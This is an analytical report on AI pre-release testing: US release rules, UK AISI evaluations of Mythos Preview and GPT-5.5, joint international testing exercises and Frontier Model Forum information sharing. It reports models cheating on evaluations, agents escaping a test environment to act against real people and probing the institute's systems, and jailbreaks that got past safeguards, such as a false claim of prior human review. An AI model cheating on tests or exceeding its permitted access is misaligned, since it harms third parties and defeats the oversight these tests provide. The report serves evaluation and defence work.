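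Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) charged in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was now choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The claim about customers has fairly good support, at least for those who want a covered model before its general release. The claim about companies goes beyond the public evidence, since the order creates no power to block a release. The framework itself might settle the matter.

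It is reasonable to keep part of the process secret. If the government published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Some tasks might also reveal weaknesses in real systems. The administration gave a broader justification. It told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and it also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. But rules about how many days a developer should provide, or how to appeal against a designation, would help an attacker much less than a list of tasks. The government could probably publish such rules and keep the benchmark classified.

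*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that in October the White House began requiring AI companies to disclose security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported that the White House called the requirement a national security obligation but specified no penalties. The requirement applies only after an incident, and developers can still decline to provide a model for testing beforehand.

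The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters added that CAISI plays a role in the framework for testing models before deployment. That role may be larger than the order's wording suggests.

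### Who checks the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. The federation argues that without an outside check, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

The order's wording is slightly less clear than this suggests. It requires three agencies to jointly develop the benchmark and determine the threshold for designating a model, and it assigns "such a determination" to the director. This could mean the threshold, the designation of each model, or both. The federation's reading is plausible, and its main point holds on any of these readings because the order requires consultation only among government officials.

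If the threshold is too high, a model that can break into a power company's network might reach customers before the government has looked at it, and if it is too low, developers may hold back harmless models for up to a month. Since the benchmark and the threshold are both secret, outsiders can't tell whether the director has set the threshold too high, too low or about right.

The federation proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement would bring in technical expertise without publishing the tasks, though it would take some time. It would do less to make the assessment independent of the government, because the centres work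 under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA.

The choice of trusted partners also lacks outside scrutiny. The order includes no criteria for them, so a hospital group that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or wasn't on a developer's customer list. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner would do with the model. This proposal seems easier to adopt than a reform of the benchmark, because the criteria needn't reveal anything about how the government tests for hacking ability.

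### Why the Forum doesn't receive models

The Forum does not appear to receive its members' unreleased models. None of its current work requires it to have them, and its membership conditions do not require companies to submit them.

The Frontier Model Forum would find it hard to get access to unreleased models because its members are competitors. If Google gave the Forum a new model a month before launch, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would help run the organisation testing it. They could judge from even a few scores how far ahead Google was and whether to bring forward their own releases. If their engineers could use the model directly, they could also train their own models on its answers.

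Competition law also makes it harder for developers to share unreleased models through the Forum. Exchanging details of unreleased products may make it easier for companies to avoid competing, and regulators could suspect collusion even if the companies meant only to discuss safety. A developer would also have to trust the Forum to protect a model that might be worth billions of dollars, and to treat a bad result fairly when the developer's rivals could benefit from it.

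The Forum could reduce these problems by hiring separate staff, keeping the models and raw results away from member companies, and letting an outside body supervise the work. But it would have to become a very different organisation, and it would still lack the classified knowledge that governments can bring to a test. For now, a developer that wants an outside opinion can give its model to an institute or a private assessor without giving competitors access.

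## How an institute tests a model before release

When an institute tests a new model, it chooses the risks to examine, prepares tasks, brings out as much of the model's ability as it can, attacks the safeguards, scores the results and reports to the developer. Ideally, it tests again after the developer makes fixes. The fullest public account from 2026 is UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, which covers only what the model could do. UK AISI's work that spring on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how it tests safeguards.

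Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it decided against general release because the model's abilities had increased so much. UK AISI was therefore testing a model that the public could not use.

### Choosing the risks and preparing the tasks

An institute can't test every model for every danger. UK AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. By then it had built sets of tests covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, work it said had taken thousands of hours. Developers often have a near-final model only shortly before launch, so an institute needs most of its tests ready before it receives the model.

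The published results for Mythos Preview cover cyberattacks. Some of these results come from capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each task tests a particular skill, and UK AISI grades the tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that manages each step separately may still fail to complete the full sequence. UK AISI therefore also built cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment.

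### Bringing out the model's full ability

UK AISI directed Mythos Preview to carry out attacks and gave it access to the simulated networks. It also let the model work for a long time, with limits set in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The model had five attempts at each practitioner and expert task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, it had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

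The model's performance on the ranges was still improving at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to improve further with more. The published results are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. In a later summary of its research, UK AISI reported that raising the limit on computation changes agents' measured ability and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

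Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI dealt with this by giving both UK AISI and CAISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts questioned launch versions about hacking and switched to the other checkpoint when they met a refusal. Most of their work thus stayed close to what customers would get, and refusals didn't stop them from finding out what the model knew.

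### Scoring the results

| Test | Effort allowed | Result for Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 5 attempts per task, up to 50 million tokens each | 73% of attempts succeeded |
| The Last Ones | 10 attempts, up to 100 million tokens each | Completed 3 times; average of 22 of 32 steps |
| Cooling Tower | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Not completed |

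No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Since three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, just over half.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. If it succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would worry a company with a weak network, because an attacker can try again.

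The expert tasks are also few. OpenAI's system card says GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. Both numbers are consistent with the model solving 19 of 21 tasks. In that case, one more solved task would have raised the score by almost five points.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts at these tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, it would have solved more than 99% of the tasks within five attempts (1 − 0.333^5). The actual figure was lower, so a few tasks were probably much harder for it than the rest. Those tasks may show more about the limits of its ability than the average does.

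Testers also have to check that a model did not cheat to get its score, for instance by finding the solution online. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

UK AISI staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes. For its study of cheating, the institute also used another language model as a monitor to search the records for forbidden actions. Asking the tested models about their conduct is unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often didn't mention the cheating. UK AISI says that, to its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in its published results, though it accepts that its monitor may miss some attempts.

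UK AISI concluded from the Mythos Preview results that the model could at least attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the ranges had no active defenders, lacked some common security tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. On Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the office computing part of the range and never reached the industrial part, so its failure there does not show that industrial equipment is safe.

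### Attacking the safeguards and checking the fixes

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its hacking ability. OpenAI had several layers of protection against cyber misuse. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast program picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a slower one, which blocked the most dangerous answers. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it limited some of the model's more sensitive abilities to users whose identity it had verified.

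OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious requests that the safeguards were supposed to stop. The testers then looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to comply with every request in the set. They found one after six hours of expert work, and it also worked in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent.

Safeguards used to fail in less than six hours. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time experts need is an incomplete measure of safety, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who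 could never have found it themselves.

After UK AISI reported the jailbreak, OpenAI made several updates to its safeguards, but the system card doesn't identify the layers that changed. UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers. That is some reassurance about the safeguards in general, but it doesn't establish that they stopped the technique UK AISI had found.

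Anthropic gave more detail about its fixes in September 2025, when it described its work with the British and American institutes. Government testers had found that they could get an exchange past the company's filters by adding text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the filters. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that technique.

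*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. The count gives little indication of how serious they were or how many the developers fixed. Still, the examples from OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that the tests can change a product. A report of a working jailbreak gives engineers a specific flaw to fix, but a high score on a hacking test is harder to act on because it doesn't show which safeguard would be sufficient.

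### What an institute can add

Government testers can use information that companies don't have. UK AISI works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. If a model suggests a method for making a toxic chemical, a defence scientist might know from classified records that the method fails at scale, or that a similar one has worked.

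There is little public evidence of how much this advantage matters, partly because an institute can't publish classified results. The Last Ones relies on common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, so a skilled private company could probably have built something similar. OpenAI runs 15 cyber range scenarios of its own. Classified knowledge is likely to matter more for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, about which the institutes publish less.

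An institute benefits from working with several developers because staff who have broken one company's filters can try the same idea on another's. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer's own testers may be just as skilled, but they rarely see a competitor's unreleased model or the inner workings of its safeguards. The Forum can pass on lessons that its members choose to share, but it doesn't have a team that attacks their models.

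Private evaluators can also gain experience across developers. The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, works with several frontier labs. A government institute is unusual because it can combine such experience with classified knowledge.

### Where the tests fall short

A shortage of time may affect the checking of results more than the running of tests. An institute can run many copies of a model at once, but its staff still have to review the transcripts. In its work on cheating, UK AISI warned that faster releases may pressure outside evaluators to work too quickly to do the checks a reliable result requires. Cheating had already significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Retesting comes last, so it has the least time available, and a faulty version like the one OpenAI supplied can use up whatever time remains before launch.

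A longer period just before release would not solve every problem, because some risks emerge before then. In October 2026 UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) pointed out that risks now emerge while a model is still under development. OpenAI's agent, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. An institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch gets it too late to prevent such an incident. Sometimes it doesn't receive the model at all. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations in September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI.

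Models can also become too capable for the tests. In May, a month after the first results, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, given so few attempts, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. UK AISI had built both ranges to be harder than its capture-the-flag tasks, and one model had now finished both. The two checkpoints also had the same product name, so anyone who relied on the April results in May would have underestimated the model.

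UK AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported. At the later rate, tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with a little less than three times at the earlier rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

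A test built to last a year may be obsolete within months. UK AISI said in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ones with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and defenders who respond during the attack. These should be harder and more realistic, but they take more work to build and run.

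Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### The incident of July 2026

An institute's tests can endanger people outside it. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert,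 and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. In several cases, though, a vigilant person rather than a technical barrier prevented the agent from succeeding.

The effort to make the test realistic was part of the cause. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI, the agents were not told which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But that mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes went beyond what was permitted even when they had everything they needed.

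A week before UK AISI discovered the incident, it had publicly reported a milder warning sign. A model given an accidentally impossible task had used an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. UK AISI later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes. It tightened controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, having previously relied on general security monitoring. It also reconsidered how it designs evaluations and added checks that each task can be solved within the rules. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*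 (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had completed the first phase of this work with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing.

The pause lasted about two months, during which OpenAI released Astra, a model it classed as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. UK AISI tested Astra around the time of its release, but presumably without the highest-risk evaluations it had suspended.

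Tighter controls can also make the results less accurate, because an agent that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may score lower than it should. UK AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic by controlling access in detail instead of cutting it off. It concluded in its follow-up investigation that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. One way to do this is to simulate the outside world as well as the target. In September the institute reported on such simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

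## How institutes test models together

The International Network ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 to find out how institutes in different countries could run the same test and trust each other's results. Outside those exercises, the American and British institutes tested two models together in late 2024, before the developers released them. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview alone, with its own tasks and scoring.

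| Network exercise | Led by | Models tested | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, multilingual ability | 14, on one test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards; hacking | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two in each part, unnamed | Agents: fraud and data leaks; hacking | 9 |

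### The pilot of November 2024

The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. To learn how to run a test together, experts from the three leading institutes met every week in October and November 2024 and ran the model on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

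| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they resolved these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. About three-fifths of the mistakes in its first result therefore came from the test set-up rather than the model.

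The gap on the reading test, by contrast, arose because the institutes put different amounts of effort into elicitation. Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the passage, so the test shows whether a model will invent one. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it only basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British one. Nobody had made a mistake, since either level of effort could be right, depending on the purpose of the test.

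The American institute also ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, and the Network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### The multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, and the Network presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, and the US helped analyse the cyber results.

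*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes translated all or part of it into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights. Another language model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people from the institutes checked its classifications in the languages they knew, overruling it where they disagreed.

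One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Rates in other languages were usually slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

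The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These rates are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so the automated marks alone could have ranked the languages wrongly. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human grader thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

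Canada's team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, and that a prompt could stop being a useful test in another country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The UK led a smaller part on hacking, which used CyBench and a benchmark France had developed for its own use. After problems in the pilot, the participants agreed on prompts beforehand and used the same software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made reviewing the results faster.

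### The agent exercise

By July 2025 the Network had moved on to testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It gives no reason for the absence of the United States. The American institute had become CAISI the month before, but it stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting that December. The exercise also used CAISI's version of CyBench.

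Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each language. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, sort them into three groups:

- Some tasks simply asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- Other tasks were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. The agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction.
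- The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. For instance, the user might ask the agent to email someone who shared a name with another contact. The agent could pass by asking which one the user meant.

The larger, closed-weight model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. These rates were far below those in the multilingual exercise, which may mean that models are less safe as agents than in conversation. But the exercises used different models and tasks, and Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once.

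Mistakes in translated software also affected the scores. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the simulated tool the agent had to use, the tool could fail. Canada's team saw many more tool failures in Farsi than in English. On the leak tasks, the smaller model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Because the test counted every failed attack as safe behaviour, the higher score may have reflected inability rather than caution. The team suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, in which case it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

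Automated judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. The two language models that marked the agents' work disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. They were usually too lenient, and least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example about whether it was safe to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

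The UK led the cyber part. Its institute, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, called Model E and Model F, on CyBench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They gave the models ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode but only about a tenth on CyBench.

Faults in the test environment probably made both models look weaker than they were. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Comparing the two models without accounting for this difference would have been unfair to Model F.

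The report on the exercise also swaps two models' results in its list of key findings, and UK AISI repeated the error in its summary. According to the detailed analysis, Model E did worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F was largely unaffected. The resulting advice to find the best settings for each model before the full test is still sound, but anyone who relied on the summary to set up Model E would have wrongly concluded that temperature had little effect on it.

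### Who ran the models

The members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built most of the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored the results by its own rules. Neither Kenya nor Canada is on record as running a model in any exercise.

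Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not equip an institute to test models independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one group of tasks. They acknowledge that they can't tell from published reports whether Canada and Kenya were kept from running models or chose to do other work. Dividing the work made some sense, since Singapore needed people who could judge answers in Kiswahili but didn't need Kenya's computers. But if the Network wants ten governments to be able to check one another's results, more of them will need practice running the tests.

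### The American and British tests of 2024

While the Network was running its pilot, the American and British institutes were also testing new models before release. They first tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

Anthropic and the US and UK AI safety institutes called their testing of Claude joint. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" in parallel. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Only the US institute's results appeared for biology.

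*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, highlighted two findings from the tests of Claude. The model became considerably more useful for biological research when the testers gave it specialised software, and its safeguards had serious weaknesses. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes tested o1 on biology, hacking and software development and compared it with models that were already available. Its abilities were mostly similar, though it solved some cryptography challenges that the other models had not.

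Running separate tests was quick because each institute could use its existing tasks and keep any sensitive ones to itself. The institutes also didn't have to solve the problems that came up in the pilot. But if one institute had found a model more dangerous than the other did, they could not easily have told whether the difference came from the model or the tests.

Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether this cooperation would survive doubts about the American institute's future and Britain's apparent reluctance to make testing compulsory. The cooperation has survived in a looser form. Both institutes worked with Anthropic on its safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI gave both the same two versions of GPT-5.5 in 2026. But the institutes don't seem to have published another joint report like the two from 2024. Their findings now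 tend to appear in developers' system cards or in each institute's own publications.

### Developing methods and informing a release

The Network ran its exercises to develop testing methods, while the American and British institutes looked for dangers in particular models not yet released to the public. The Network warned that the results of its multilingual exercise did not show whether any model was unsafe or fit for release, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the agent exercise was not meant to rank models.

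The models fit this distinction, although one of the agents and one of the judges in the Network's agent exercise had closed weights. The Network didn't name these two, but the report cites their developers' statements about which languages they support, so they were probably products already on sale.

Institutes can cooperate much more easily on models that are already available. They can share code and transcripts, spend months finding a bug, and publish what they learn. When they test a model before its release, they have to work to the developer's schedule and keep its information confidential. They might not discover a mistake like Singapore's first GSM8K score until after the launch.

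### What the Network is for

The Network's stated purpose has narrowed. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it was meant to start a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. In February 2026, UK AISI said the Network had refocused on the science of evaluation, which would help people trust AI and adopt it with confidence. NIST also described the Network's work as strengthening that science, but said CAISI's own aim in the Network was to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British and American governments can work together on how to score a benchmark without sharing a purpose, but they would find it harder to agree on which models to test together or what to do about a bad result.

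The pilot is the best argument for starting with methods, because three expert teams got noticeably different scores for the same model on school mathematics. If they had been testing an unreleased model against a danger threshold, one team might have placed it above the threshold and another below, and the developer could have picked the result it preferred. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) welcomed the early multilingual work as a step towards more reliable testing across languages.

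The institutes also learned from one exercise to the next. For the agent exercise, they used two automated judges instead of one and kept the judges' marks separate from the human graders' sheets to avoid influencing the graders. The Network's July 2026 guidance covers some of the same issues, such as checking automated marks against human ones.

The Network has arguably avoided the hard part of joint testing, though. It has never tested an unreleased model, so it hasn't had to work out how ten governments could get access to one, protect it, and share findings too dangerous to publish. A developer may trust two governments with a new model but not ten. The American and British tests also show that institutes can examine a model before release without first agreeing on a common method.

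Lessons from testing weak models may not apply to strong ones. In the agent exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Nine months later, Mythos Preview, which had completed all of CyBench, was still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber ranges. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need higher limits. But testing Models E and F could not give the Network experience with a model that finishes the benchmark or breaks out of the test environment.

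The argument for working on methods first was strong in 2024, but it gets weaker the longer the Network goes without using them on a model that matters. Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after the one in July 2025. A good next step would be for several institutes to follow the 2026 guidance independently on one of the strongest available models and compare their scores. This wouldn't require secret access, and it would show whether the guidance has solved the problem the pilot exposed.

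## How rival developers share what they find

Institutes that compare notes on a downloadable model reveal little of their own information, but a developer that reports a flaw in its safeguards tells competitors about a weakness in its own product. The developer may still benefit overall if its competitors report their flaws too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that news of a risk found by one company can lead another to revise its safety policies or improve its emergency plans.

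### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all six of its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and the agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or harmful examples that someone has planted in its training data.
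- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share what it knows about the people responsible and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. During that time, it also helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. Those findings were already public. The agreement is more ambitious because it also covers findings that a company wants to keep confidential.

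The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all concerning safety or security. For example, a recipient may use the information to improve its evaluations, safeguards, monitoring or incident response plans, but not to make its model better at ordinary tasks. The Forum has summarised the agreement but does not appear to have published its text, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that breaks these rules.

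### How a finding would travel

Suppose testers at one member company discover a technique that defeats their model's safeguards and suspect it would also work on competitors' models. The technique is a vulnerability under the agreement, so the company may share it but doesn't have to.

A company that finds a technique for attacking its own model would first have to decide when to tell other developers. If it shares the technique at once, more people will know about the flaw before the company has fixed it. If it waits, attackers may find the same technique and use it on the other companies' models. Software security has customs for this. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The Frontier Model Forum has not announced any deadline for its members.

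The company's lawyers would probably check the report first and remove anything competitors shouldn't see, such as a launch date or test scores for an unreleased model. The company would then send it through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems for this, but it hasn't described the steps. It is not clear whether an item goes to all five other members at once, whether the sender can choose the recipients or remain anonymous, or whether anyone has to reply.

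A recipient could then try the technique on its own models and, if it worked, add it to its tests, train the models to resist it, and adjust the filters. The permission to look for vulnerabilities covers only an organisation's "own systems", so it would not cover using the technique to attack a competitor's product. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how another company's filters failed can't forget it when working on something else.

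Recipients also need to know how urgent a warning is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for hacking-related jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can put it to use, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

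The Forum's own rating framework followed in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compared it to CVSS, the scoring system the software industry uses for security flaws. A common scale should help the six companies sort their warnings, but a recipient would still have to do its own rating, because the same technique might unlock expert hacking skills in one company's model and nothing useful in another's.

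### What the members have shared

In its February 2026 *Progress Update* on the first year of sharing, the Forum said that members had exchanged information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. The Forum also reported using the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

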